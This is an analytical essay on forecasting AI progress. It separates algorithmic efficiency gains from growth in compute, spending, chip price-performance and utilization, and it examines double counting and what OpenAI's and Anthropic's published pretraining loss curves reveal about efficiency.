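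In 2025 a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP. In 2026 it trains a better one with new methods and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. From the loss curve of the 2025 methods, it estimates that they would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model:

gain at the 2026 scale = 10²⁶/(3 × 10²⁵) ≈ 3.3.

Davidson rounds this to 3. If the new methods work better in larger runs, part of this gain comes from the additional compute. The company should therefore also train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model:

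gain at the 2025 scale = (2.5 × 10²⁵)/10²⁵ = 2.5.

The size of the correction depends on how much compute grew between the two models. If the gain grows with compute as fast as it does between the LSTM and the transformer, a threefold increase in compute inflates the estimated gain by a factor of 1.5, and a thousandfold increase by a factor of about 15. Davidson guesses that companies compare their methods every few months, which would make the bias small. Estimates that compare today's models with much older methods would need a far larger correction. But even a small correction compounds over time. Over five years with constant compute, 3.3-fold progress per year would multiply efficiency by about 410, and 2.5-fold progress by about 98.

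The uncorrected gain of 3.3 is valid in a forecast where compute keeps growing. Measured by the 2025 methods, the company's effective compute grew tenfold, from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. This is roughly the threefold growth in compute times the gain of 3.3 at the new scale. It is also the corrected gain of 2.5 times 4, because tripling compute with the new methods is worth a fourfold increase under the old ones. Multiplying the corrected gain by the threefold growth in compute gives only 7.5, which leaves out the part of the improvement that depends on having both.

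## Separating algorithmic progress from chip prices and spending

Davidson's correction compares old and new methods at the same amount of compute, which requires loss curves that usually only the developer has. Outside forecasters have to combine published trends in compute, spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress, and these trends overlap. If engineers improve communication between chips, one analyst may record the gain as more compute, another as cheaper compute and a third as a better algorithm.

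### Compute growth in logarithms

According to Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval from fourfold to sixfold. The table splits this growth using Epoch AI's November 2026 figures for spending and price-performance.

| Factor | Annual growth | Natural logarithm | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on a run | 3.50 | 1.25 | Estimated costs |
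| Price-performance | 1.49 | 0.40 | Chip specifications and estimated prices |
| Utilization and errors | 0.96 | −0.04 | Residual |
| Training compute | 5.00 | 1.61 | Counts and estimates for each model |

Spending accounts for a little over three-quarters of the growth in compute, and price-performance for about a quarter. Utilization is the residual after dividing annual compute growth (5×) by growth in spending (3.5×) and price-performance (1.49×). The result is 0.96, which would mean utilization fell by 4 percent a year. But the residual would be 0.77 if compute grew fourfold and 1.15 if it grew sixfold, so these figures don't establish whether utilization rose or fell. The periods also differ, because the price-performance data begin in 2023.

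Spending is the least certain of the inputs. Developers publish little about what their runs cost, so Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) built a cost model from hardware, energy, cloud rental and staff expenses. They estimated that the cost of the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with an interval from 2.0 to 2.9. Using 2.4 instead of 3.5 raises the residual to 1.4-fold a year. To account for that, utilization would have had to rise more than fivefold in five years. It did not, so most of the residual must come from combining different periods and different sets of models. A good fit can also mislead, because the terms agree by construction when an analyst derives both the cost and the compute of a run from the same chip-hours.

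Company-wide spending is a poor substitute for the cost of a single training run because it covers much more. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, and reports that the company's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. The final run's share of research spending also varies between companies. In Epoch AI's comparison of three companies, the share was higher at the Chinese developer MiniMax than at its competitor Z.ai.

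The decomposition into chip speed, number of chips and training time has a firmer basis, because developers disclose all three for some models. For those models, Epoch AI finds that the product of the three has grown 4.27-fold a year since 2018 and training compute 4.17-fold, so changes in utilization explain almost none of the growth. The few direct estimates of utilization rise slightly, which would account for about 7 percent of the growth. The other shares depend somewhat on which models Epoch includes. The number of chips accounts for 40 percent of the growth among the top ten models and 48 percent among the top five. As a rough check, chip speed and chip numbers together grew 2.4-fold a year, close to the 2.5-fold annual growth that Epoch AI finds in the performance of leading AI supercomputers since 2019.

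The growth in training time will probably end first. If it stopped and nothing replaced it, 4.17-fold growth would slow to about 2.7-fold. Epoch AI notes that developers could add chips faster or distribute runs across more clusters, and methods like DiLoCo would make the second option easier. The version based on money counts a longer run as higher spending because the developer pays for more chip-hours.

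Chip speed and price-performance are also easy to confuse. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the performance of its 2016 P100 and costs about 5.5 times as much in constant dollars, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. A forecaster who multiplies growth in spending by growth in chip speed over this period would overstate growth in compute by a factor of about 5.5, because the faster chips also cost more.

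### What price-performance includes

Epoch AI measures price-performance by dividing the combined performance of all AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers spent on them. The fitted growth rate is 49 percent a year, with an interval from 36 to 66 percent. Actual growth was uneven, at about 6 percent a year until mid-2024 and then roughly a doubling each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market. Applying the average rate to a training run from early 2024 would therefore overstate the performance its developer got per dollar.

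Some of the growth in performance per dollar doesn't come from better chips. The H100's performance per dollar rose by a quarter between early 2023 and the end of 2025 because its inflation-adjusted price fell. Profit margins also affect the comparison between chips. Google's TPU v6e appears to offer 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but Epoch prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, and Nvidia's at what customers pay Nvidia. A developer who switches from the GB300 to the TPU v6e may save a lot of money, but none of the saving would be algorithmic progress.

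Epoch's chip index covers only chips. Fattorini and colleagues estimate that the network between servers accounts for 9 to 13 percent of development cost, and server components for 15 to 22 percent. If a low-communication training method halved the network cost, total development cost would fall by about 5 or 6 percent. A forecaster should count this as cheaper hardware per FLOP, although Epoch's index would not include the saving.

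### Restoring lost utilization

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steve Byrnes (2026) describes a simple way to count a gain twice. A developer training at 60 percent utilization buys more chips. Communication problems in the larger cluster reduce utilization to 40 percent until engineers bring it back to 60. The table assumes that the number of chips doubles and that each has a peak of 1,000 trillion FLOP/s.

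| | Chips | Utilization | Useful FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original cluster | 10,000 | 60% | 6.0 × 10¹⁸ |
| Larger cluster, before the repair | 20,000 | 40% | 8.0 × 10¹⁸ |
| Larger cluster, after the repair | 20,000 | 60% | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ |

If a forecaster records the doubling of compute and also credits the engineers with a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, effective compute appears to triple. But the 1.5-fold gain only repaired an earlier drop of about a third. A forecaster who counts the repair separately must also count the drop, which gives a twofold increase (2 × 0.67 × 1.5 = 2).

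The repair is still valuable, because without it the extra 10,000 chips would have increased useful speed by only a third. A study of how much engineers contribute, perhaps meant to predict what automated engineers could add, should compare the tuned cluster with an untuned one and count the full factor of 1.5. But a forecast of effective compute already includes that factor in the growth in compute.

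Byrnes thinks outsiders overlook a lot of engineering in this way. As clusters grow and chips get faster, engineers work hard to keep the chips busy, but outsiders see constant utilization and conclude that the company merely bought more hardware. Published utilization figures are consistent with this. A commenter's reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, which Claude largely drafted, lists 30 percent for Megatron-LM on a single chip in 2019, 46 percent for Google's PaLM on about 6,000 chips in 2022, and 39 percent for Meta's Llama 4 on 32,000 chips in 2025. The highest figure on the list is 55 percent, so utilization varied by less than a factor of 2 over six years.

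The reply uses these figures to dispute an earlier version of Byrnes's post, which had put the gain from system optimizations at up to 20-fold. Byrnes accepted the point about large runs but kept the 20-fold figure for a different comparison, between a hasty first implementation and a mature one on the same hardware. Both numbers can be right, but a forecaster needs the change in utilization from one frontier run to the next, which has been small.

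### Shorter numbers and new chips

Gains from lower-precision arithmetic can also be counted twice, as both algorithmic progress and better hardware. In Byrnes's second example, Anthropic buys new chips that handle shorter numbers efficiently, and its staff adapt the training method to use them with little loss of quality. Training becomes 1.3 times cheaper. The staff may regard this as an algorithmic improvement, but an outsider who tracks peak FLOP per dollar has already counted it as better hardware. Multiplying the two estimates counts the same gain twice and gives 1.69.

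Several conventions give the right answer if the forecaster uses one consistently. For example, a chip might have a peak speed of 1,000 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers and 2,000 trillion for 8-bit numbers. If a developer switches from 16 to 8 bits and still reaches 40 percent of the peak for the format in use, useful speed rises from 400 to 800 trillion FLOP/s.

| Convention | Price-performance | Utilization | Separate factor for format | Product |
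|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak for the format in use | 2 | 1 | None | 2 |
| 16-bit peak throughout | 1 | 2 | None | 2 |
| Bit-operations | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| New peak for price, old peak for utilization | 2 | 2 | None | 4 |

Epoch AI's price-performance series measures performance in bit-operations, which are a chip's peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in the number format, so halving the bits and doubling the speed leaves the result unchanged. The series' growth of 49 percent a year therefore excludes the direct benefit of shorter number formats. If developers moved from 16 to 8 bits over four years, a forecast that starts from spending would need an additional factor of about 1.19 a year during that period.

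Any reduction in quality counts toward the algorithmic factor. If 8-bit training needs 3 percent more FLOP to reach the same loss, its compute-equivalent gain is 0.97. Credit for the software work that makes a new format usable is harder to assign. A commenter on Byrnes's post observes that developers have to re-optimize their code for every new chip, often to use its new features, so any division of the credit between hardware and software is partly arbitrary. Assigning all the credit to the chip's peak speed for the format in use at least avoids counting it twice.

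### When compute is itself an estimate

Forecasters can misattribute a gain even if they count each factor once. An analyst who estimates compute from chip-hours and an assumed utilization will mistake an unnoticed rise in utilization for algorithmic progress. If utilization rises by 10 percent a year while the analyst keeps the assumption fixed, threefold annual algorithmic progress looks like 3.3-fold, and after five years the compute estimate is too low by a factor of 1.6. An unnoticed fall in utilization, perhaps because clusters have grown, makes algorithmic progress look slower than it is.

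Training compute can be estimated as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, without assuming how fully the chips were used. But developers of closed models often keep N or D secret, and estimates based on hardware need an assumed utilization rate. This makes the decomposition of compute growth partly circular for those models, because an analyst who assumes 40 percent utilization for every run will find that utilization contributed nothing to growth. Only the few runs with both an operation count and a hardware record provide evidence about utilization's contribution.

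### Amodei's compute multipliers

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses a much broader notion of progress. He describes "compute multipliers" that AI companies regularly discover. A multiplier of 2 lets a developer reach a given score on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million. Multipliers of about 1.2 are frequent, those of about 2 turn up sometimes, and those of about 10 occur every once in a while. A multiplier can be a change to the model's architecture or a more efficient way of running the model on its hardware. Amodei adds that new generations of hardware have the same effect.

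Amodei's estimate of the overall rate starts from the 1.68-fold annual progress that Hernandez and Brown found for image classifiers. Amodei notes that this figure leaves out efficiency and hardware, thinks progress has probably sped up significantly since, and guesses that the rate is now about fourfold a year. It is unclear whether this guess includes efficiency and hardware.

Amodei's use of the number suggests that it refers to cost. He applies a fourfold annual fall in the "cost curve" to judge whether DeepSeek-V3 was surprisingly cheap to train. After a year of normal progress, a model would cost about a quarter as much to train as its American predecessors. Amodei considers DeepSeek-V3 about twofold worse on the scaling curve, so a training cost one-eighth of theirs would have been on trend. He also compares this with the price customers paid for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was roughly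 a tenth of GPT-4's, but that is the price of using a model rather than training one.

If the fourfold rate includes cheaper hardware, dividing it by the 1.49-fold growth in price-performance leaves 2.7-fold. That is close to the rate Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, but the inputs are too rough for the agreement to mean much. The choice of which growth rate to multiply by the fourfold figure matters more. Multiplying it by fivefold growth in training compute gives 20-fold growth in effective compute each year. If the fourfold figure is a fall in cost, it should be multiplied by the 3.5-fold growth in spending instead, which gives 14-fold. Over five years, the difference compounds to a factor of about 6.

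### Byrnes's objection and the replies

If efficiency improved fourfold a year, it would increase about 16,000-fold in seven years. Byrnes, who acknowledges having no experience training language models, finds it unbelievable that algorithms alone could account for such a gain and suspects that Amodei's multipliers include a lot of double counting.

Byrnes separately estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm, excluding the transformer itself and well-chosen settings for training it, have given less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. In this estimate, mixture-of-experts models contribute a factor of 2 or 3, and five smaller changes together contribute less than 1.5. Another factor of 2 allows for techniques that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* did not test, which brings the product to at most about 9.

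A second group of innovations makes long contexts possible. With the original form of attention, memory demands beyond a certain length would push utilization toward zero. Multi-query attention reduced the memory needed but made models worse, and later designs recovered most of the lost quality. Byrnes considers this group very important but cannot quantify its effect. In a forecast, its main effect is to allow runs that would otherwise have been impractical.

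The rest of Amodei's total would have to come from better data or hardware-specific optimizations. Byrnes argues that optimizations cannot sustain exponential growth for long, because they reach limits such as full utilization or one bit per number. If they still make up a large part of the total, someone must be counting the same utilization gain again each time engineers restore lost utilization.

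The most damaging reply disputes the total. A commenter pointed out that Amodei estimated the present rate and did not claim that it had held for seven years. Byrnes responded by lowering the figure to at least 3,000-fold, arguing that just three of the very large multipliers would give 1,000. But 3,000-fold over seven years still requires an average of 3.1-fold a year. If the growth rate rose steadily from 1.68-fold to fourfold, which is a natural reading of Amodei's text, the total would be about 800-fold. That leaves much less for double counting to explain. Byrnes doubts that progress has sped up so much, because researchers usually find the easiest gains first. The commenter countered that the number of researchers has grown and that AI may already be helping them.

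Another objection is that the tally leaves out too much. The reply about open data lists 15 techniques from DeepSeek and Kimi models that the Gundlach team never tested, and puts Muon alone at about a factor of 2, though careful comparisons of Muon mostly found less. A member of the Gundlach team answered that their paper deliberately covered only innovations up to mid-2023. That defends the paper, but the tally still cannot put an upper limit on progress since then.

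The same reply gives an example of a large gain without any obvious new algorithm. Gopher, from 2021, reached the same HellaSwag scores as two model families from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, with roughly a tenth of the compute. Byrnes suggests that the training data could explain this, since Gopher's collection contained 2.1 terabytes of books, about 20 times as much as the public collection used to train the other two. Nobody tested this by training the models on the same text, so the tenfold gain could come from data, from unpublished training skill or from both. Forecasters who include data in algorithmic progress would count the gain as algorithmic progress in any of these cases.

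Commenters disagreed about that boundary too. One had assumed that compute multipliers include better data, and pointed out that an algorithm selected the text in FineWeb-Edu, a popular educational dataset. Another argued that reinforcement learning is a measurable efficiency gain, because it lets a smaller model match a larger one trained without it. Byrnes replied that Amodei's description of compute multipliers did not seem to refer to reinforcement learning, and the commenter agreed, because Amodei discusses it separately as a change of paradigm. A forecaster who uses the fourfold rate therefore cannot be sure that it covers post-training.

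### Nanochat and GPT-2

Byrnes tests the tally on a small example. Nanochat, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, trains a model that matches GPT-2 on CORE, a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours. By Karpathy's account they cost $8 an hour each, or about $43,000 in total. Nanochat takes 3 hours on eight H100s and costs $73. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, which means that it halved every nine months. Byrnes offers a rough split:

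| Factor | Gain | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Better learning algorithm | 5 | 25% |
| Optimizations | 2.5 | 14% |
| Better data | 8 | 33% |
| All together | 600 | 100% |

The implied rate of progress depends on which rows one includes. The total cost fell 2.5-fold a year. Excluding cheaper hardware, the rate is 1.9-fold, and excluding optimizations as well, it is 1.7-fold. This last figure covers learning algorithms and data together, which matches the usual definition of algorithmic progress. The learning algorithm alone improved only 1.26-fold a year.

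All four factors are estimates rather than measurements. The hardware factor of about 6 assumes that FLOP per dollar grew 30 percent a year for seven years, and does not use the specifications or prices of the two chips. Byrnes chose the other three as plausible values that fit the total. Moving a factor of 2 from data to the learning algorithm would leave the product unchanged.

Counting the operations used to train GPT-2 could test part of the split. Hardware and optimizations make each FLOP cheaper, while better algorithms and data reduce how many FLOP the training needs. Nanochat's 24 chip-hours provide about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP at 50 percent utilization, and the split implies that GPT-2 took 40 times as much, or about 1.7 × 10²¹. If GPT-2's actual count were much lower, cheaper FLOP would have to explain more of the saving. The optimization factor can also be checked. If it comes entirely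 from better utilization, GPT-2 ran at only 20 percent. One commenter, doubting a larger factor in the earlier version of the post, pointed out that TPUs are known for high utilization, about 95 percent on a plain matrix multiplication compared with about 60 percent for GPUs.

The example is also weak evidence about larger runs. The improved split between parameters and tokens, for instance, has little effect at this scale but a large one in the largest runs. CORE tests knowledge and reasoning, so training on educational text may improve CORE scores more than it improves general text prediction.

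Measuring training time on fixed hardware would remove chip prices from the comparison but not the other ambiguities. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest running since May 2024, participants train a small version of GPT-2 to a set loss as fast as they can. The Muon optimizer shortened training by reducing the compute needed. Installing a newer version of PyTorch, the software library that runs the training code, made training another 9 percent faster without changing what the model learned. Training time alone does not distinguish the first improvement, which is algorithmic progress, from the second, which is better hardware utilization.

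### Falling prices for using models

The price of using a finished model has fallen much faster than the cost of training one, and forecasters sometimes take this as evidence of algorithmic progress in training. Epoch AI found that the price per token of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. For other benchmarks and performance levels, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

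Token prices can exaggerate the fall in the price of a given level of performance, because newer models often write far more tokens before they answer. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore estimated the price of running an entire benchmark. They combined archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with records of how many tokens each model used, and fitted the logarithm of the price to score and date. They included only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. For a given score, the price fell 5- to 10-fold a year.

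Part of the fall in prices comes from thinner profit margins and cheaper chips. To remove the effect of margins, the team looked at open-weight models, which any company can host, so competition should keep their prices near cost. It then divided the trend by the fall in hardware prices. The remaining decline was about threefold a year, which the team interprets as algorithmic progress, including better data and distillation.

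This threefold rate measures the price of using a model, so it does not confirm the similar estimates for training. That price depends mainly on the model's active parameters and on how many tokens it writes, and developers can lower it by spending more on training. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens takes 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP to train and about 140 billion FLOP per token in use. If a model with 35 billion parameters performs equally well after training on 4.2 trillion tokens, it takes half as much arithmetic per token in use but 8.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, which is 50 percent more.

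Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of the threefold rate. A commenter objected that distillation should produce a one-time drop in price, because small models improve only as fast as the large ones they imitate. Byrnes replied that improvement in the large models is enough to keep prices falling. If a developer needs 100 billion parameters to reach a given level of performance by distilling an older model, 40 billion may suffice with a better teacher. The price of that performance therefore falls as long as the largest models improve, even if they improve only because developers spend more on training them. In that case, a forecaster who adds the price trend to the growth in training compute counts the effect of larger teachers twice.

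The threefold rate is also a residual, so any error in the hardware correction affects it. Generating text depends heavily on memory and on communication between chips, which peak FLOP/s does not measure. Epoch AI reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. These data are newer than most of the prices in the study, but if hardware's capacity to generate text was already growing faster than its FLOP/s, dividing by the price of FLOP/s counts some hardware progress as algorithmic progress.

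The rate also varies with performance. On the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell 1.7-fold. Over the same period, the cost of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year because they were larger and reasoned at greater length. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate helps predict when existing capabilities will become affordable, but it doesn't measure how efficiently developers train models, which would require each model's training compute.

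### Assigning each saving to one factor

To keep the accounts straight, a forecaster can enter each saving only under the factor that it changes:

| Saving | Where it goes |
|---|---|
| Lower loss from the same FLOP, through Muon or better data | Algorithmic progress |
| Less waiting for communication, less recomputation | Utilization, net of losses from larger clusters |
| Faster number formats, cheaper chips or networks, thinner margins | Price-performance |
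| Memory savings that make a larger run feasible | The limit on training compute |
| A lower price for using a finished model | No factor in a forecast of training |

Some techniques need two entries. DiLoCo with eight replicas, for example, can be entered as a utilization gain on a slow link and as a factor of 0.8 under algorithmic progress. An 8-bit format improves price-performance, but any loss of quality reduces the algorithmic factor.

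The factors to multiply depend on whether a forecast starts from training compute or from spending. The observed fivefold annual growth in training compute already includes spending, price-performance and utilization, so it only needs to be multiplied by algorithmic progress. If algorithmic progress is threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A forecast that starts from spending has to include every factor. With constant utilization, multiplying the annual growth in spending (3.5), price-performance (1.49) and algorithmic efficiency (3) gives nearly the same result, about 16-fold. Multiplying the fivefold growth by both price-performance and algorithmic progress gives 22-fold, because it counts the cheaper chips twice.

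## What developers' loss curves reveal about efficiency

Forecasters who multiply growth in training compute by algorithmic progress usually have to estimate both without developers' internal data. OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its own models on November 22, 2026, and Anthropic did the same on December 4. These losses reflect both compute and algorithmic progress. OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster in early 2026, so its figures are a good test of whether outsiders can distinguish the effect of more compute from that of better methods.

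### OpenAI's figures

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies should compare their models by log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss. Pachocki published OpenAI's own values even though they show competitors where the company stands. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that log-perplexity is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that produced groundbreaking mathematics. These correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 percent for the correct token.

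Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), written for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, compares 13 models since GPT-3.5 on the same held-out text from OpenAI's codebase. It fits two connected straight lines to the models' log-perplexity, which fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate. The fit leaves out an unreleased internal model. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up between 4- and 10-fold, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

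The lines plot loss by release date, which can come long after pretraining. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports losses between about 0.902 and 0.904 for GPT-4o, o1 and o3. These models probably share a base model or use very similar ones, so part of the flat stretch may reflect OpenAI's choice to build new products on older base models.

Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions two worries about the measurement. First, OpenAI switched tokenizers with GPT-4o and may not have corrected for it. If the old tokenizer splits a text into 1,000 tokens and the new one into 950, predicting the whole text equally well gives a loss of 0.90 per token with the old tokenizer and 0.947 with the new one. An uncorrected switch could therefore hide progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but it would not produce a break in 2026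 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. Second, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artifact. The blog doubts this, though OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out dataset is small.

### From loss to effective compute

Let C be training compute and g the compute-equivalent gain over a fixed reference method, so that effective compute is F = g × C. If the reference method follows the curve L = E + k × F^−a, two models with losses L₁ and L₂ differ in effective compute by

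F₂/F₁ = ((L₁ − E)/(L₂ − E))^(1/a).

The constant k cancels out, leaving E and a. Outsiders cannot read either value off OpenAI's chart, because it plots loss against date rather than training FLOP. The table shows what METR's two rates would mean for a developer that starts the year at a loss of 0.90, under four invented reference curves.

| E | a | Annual growth in effective compute at 0.022 a year | At 0.156 a year |
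|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 1.6-fold | 45-fold |
| 0 | 0.10 | 1.3-fold | 7-fold |
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 2.5-fold | 1,800-fold |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 1.6-fold | 42-fold |

The same fall in loss could mean 7-fold or 1,800-fold growth. These extremes are less plausible than the estimates in the other two rows, because researchers who fit a positive E usually also find a steeper exponent. But the first and last rows agree closely only by coincidence, since raising E to 0.5 in the last row changes its estimate from 42-fold to 140-fold.

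Even with the right curve, the loss gives only the product of compute and methods:

ln(F₂/F₁) = ln(C₂/C₁) + ln(g₂/g₁).

If effective compute grew 45-fold, the developer might have used 15 times the compute with methods three times as efficient, or three times the compute with methods 15 times as efficient. Both would produce the same loss. If the developer also disclosed that training compute had grown ninefold, the gain from better methods would be 45/9, or fivefold.

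This gain still depends on the test text, because a model better predicts text that resembles its training data. OpenAI's test text is code, so if its newer models trained on a larger share of code, part of the fall in their loss would come from that change and not from better general ability.

Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) shows how much an estimated efficiency gain can depend on the text used to measure loss. Magic, which develops coding models, fitted a curve to its models' losses against training FLOP and used it to calculate how much less compute its method needs to match other developers' models. Compared with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the gain was 47-fold on private code, 35-fold on research papers and 15-fold on mathematical reasoning. Compared with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the gains were 48-fold, 45-fold and 127-fold respectively. A forecaster who saw only the mathematics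 results would think that Nemotron's method was far more efficient than DeepSeek's, but the code results show almost no difference.

### Explanations for the faster fall

OpenAI may have reached the new rate just by training larger models. Size clearly matters, since GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from 2025, reached a loss of about 0.876, while o3 stayed at the level of GPT-4o. But on the first curve in the table, compute alone would have to grow 45-fold a year to produce the new rate, nine times the usual fivefold growth. OpenAI could sustain that only briefly, by using chips it already had.

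Better algorithms or data could have the same effect and produce the same loss. Raschka gives the mundane example of working out how much code to include in the training data. Outsiders have no list of the changes behind OpenAI's 2026 models and no experiments that measure how much each one helped.

AI systems may also have helped with the research. METR has assessed how much they speed up research at Anthropic, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had to leave out most of the evidence METR found most informative. At OpenAI, AI assistance is unlikely to have caused the initial break. A large run takes three or four months, so for a model released in early 2026, researchers must have settled most of the methods in 2025, when AI agents were weaker. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, guesses that better algorithms take three to six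 months longer to show up in pretraining than in later training. AI could have contributed more to the models from the second half of 2026. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of advances in pretraining could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem, and this explanation best fits the public timeline. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI applied the accumulated research and also had spare computing capacity for several rapid increases in scale. gw does not claim to know this, but considers it the leading hypothesis.

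A rough calculation shows that a recovery could be large enough to explain a loss of 0.76 without any increase in the underlying rate of progress. If OpenAI's available compute grew fivefold a year for two years while its pretraining runs stayed the same size, it would have 25 times as much compute to use. Threefold algorithmic progress each year would multiply that by 9, raising effective compute 225-fold. On both the first and the last curve in the table, that increase lowers a loss of 0.90 to about 0.69, which is below 0.76.

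The slow years before 2026 also fit this account. All four curves imply that OpenAI's effective compute grew at most 2.5-fold a year before the break, less than the fivefold growth in the compute of frontier models generally. GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4 by this measure, and GPT-5.5 was only about level with GPT-4.5. If this is a recovery rather than a continuing acceleration, the fall in loss should slow down once OpenAI has used up its backlog of chips and research.

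### Where systems gains could be hiding

"Failing to scale" can describe several problems. A large run might become unstable, which calls for a change in architecture or optimizer. Chips might also break down too often, wait too long for data or run out of memory. If OpenAI completed larger runs by solving these chip problems, the lower loss would come from systems gains, even though it would look the same as algorithmic progress in OpenAI's chart.

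Higher utilization alone can explain only a small part of the fall in loss. Doubling utilization doubles the training compute from the same chip time, which lowers a loss of 0.90 by about 0.03 on the first and last curves, or a fifth of one year's fall at the new rate. A technique that made much larger runs possible could explain far more.

No public evidence shows that smaller gradient messages or optimizer states caused the break. Loss data cannot show whether OpenAI used them, and gw's account mentions neither. Experience with other large runs also makes them unlikely to be the main cause. Perfect gradient compression would have saved only 2 or 3 percent of DeepSeek-V3's training time, and developers with many chips can already split the optimizer state across those chips. OpenAI may have used such methods, but crediting them with part of the break would be a guess.

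### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's data run from Claude 1 to its latest internal models. Anthropic measures loss on its own text and in its own units, so its curve can be compared with OpenAI's only in shape, not in level. METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. That pattern modestly supports the recovery explanation, since a company that never stalled would have a smaller backlog to use up.

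According to Faisal, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Outside estimates had been much higher. If forecasters assume 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a model that took 10²⁶, they will underestimate the gain from better methods by a factor of 4. But an upper limit for most models doesn't show how much compute grew from one model to the next, so forecasters can't use it to tell how much of Anthropic's curve is due to compute and how much to better methods.

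METR had access to internal data on Anthropic's capabilities, as opposed to its loss. dprkay quotes METR's conclusion that the recent acceleration did not come from faster scaling of training compute. METR could rule this out because it had seen the compute figures, which outsiders don't have for either company.

### What loss leaves out

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). But pretraining loss does not include the effects of reinforcement learning.

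Kaplan compares three OpenAI models with almost identical losses. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-4o scores 127, o1 142.5 and o3 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than all three but scores 137, below o1 and o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly the same loss, but score 130, 133 and 140. Lorica attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a minimum for a model's capability rather than a maximum.

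A forecaster who used only loss would therefore find no progress between GPT-4o and o3. A forecaster who used the index and counted only pretraining compute would find a large gain in efficiency, but part of that gain came from uncounted compute used for reinforcement learning and longer answers.

### Why capability indices show no matching break

If lower loss makes models more capable, capability scores should also rise faster when loss suddenly starts falling faster. METR found no such break in early 2026 in either the Epoch index or its own METR Capability Index (described in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). To explain this, METR researchers proposed in a December 5 research note that models also differ in how effectively they use additional output tokens, for example to reason before answering. Both indices let models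 use output tokens flexibly, so scores can rise even while the base model hardly improves.

According to Techkoll's summary of the note, the balance between these two sources of progress has varied among OpenAI's models. From 2024 to 2025, better use of output tokens could have raised scores while loss stayed nearly flat. In 2026, better pretraining could have become the main source and kept capability improving at a similar rate. METR presents this as a possibility, and it reviews this type of publication less thoroughly than its research reports.

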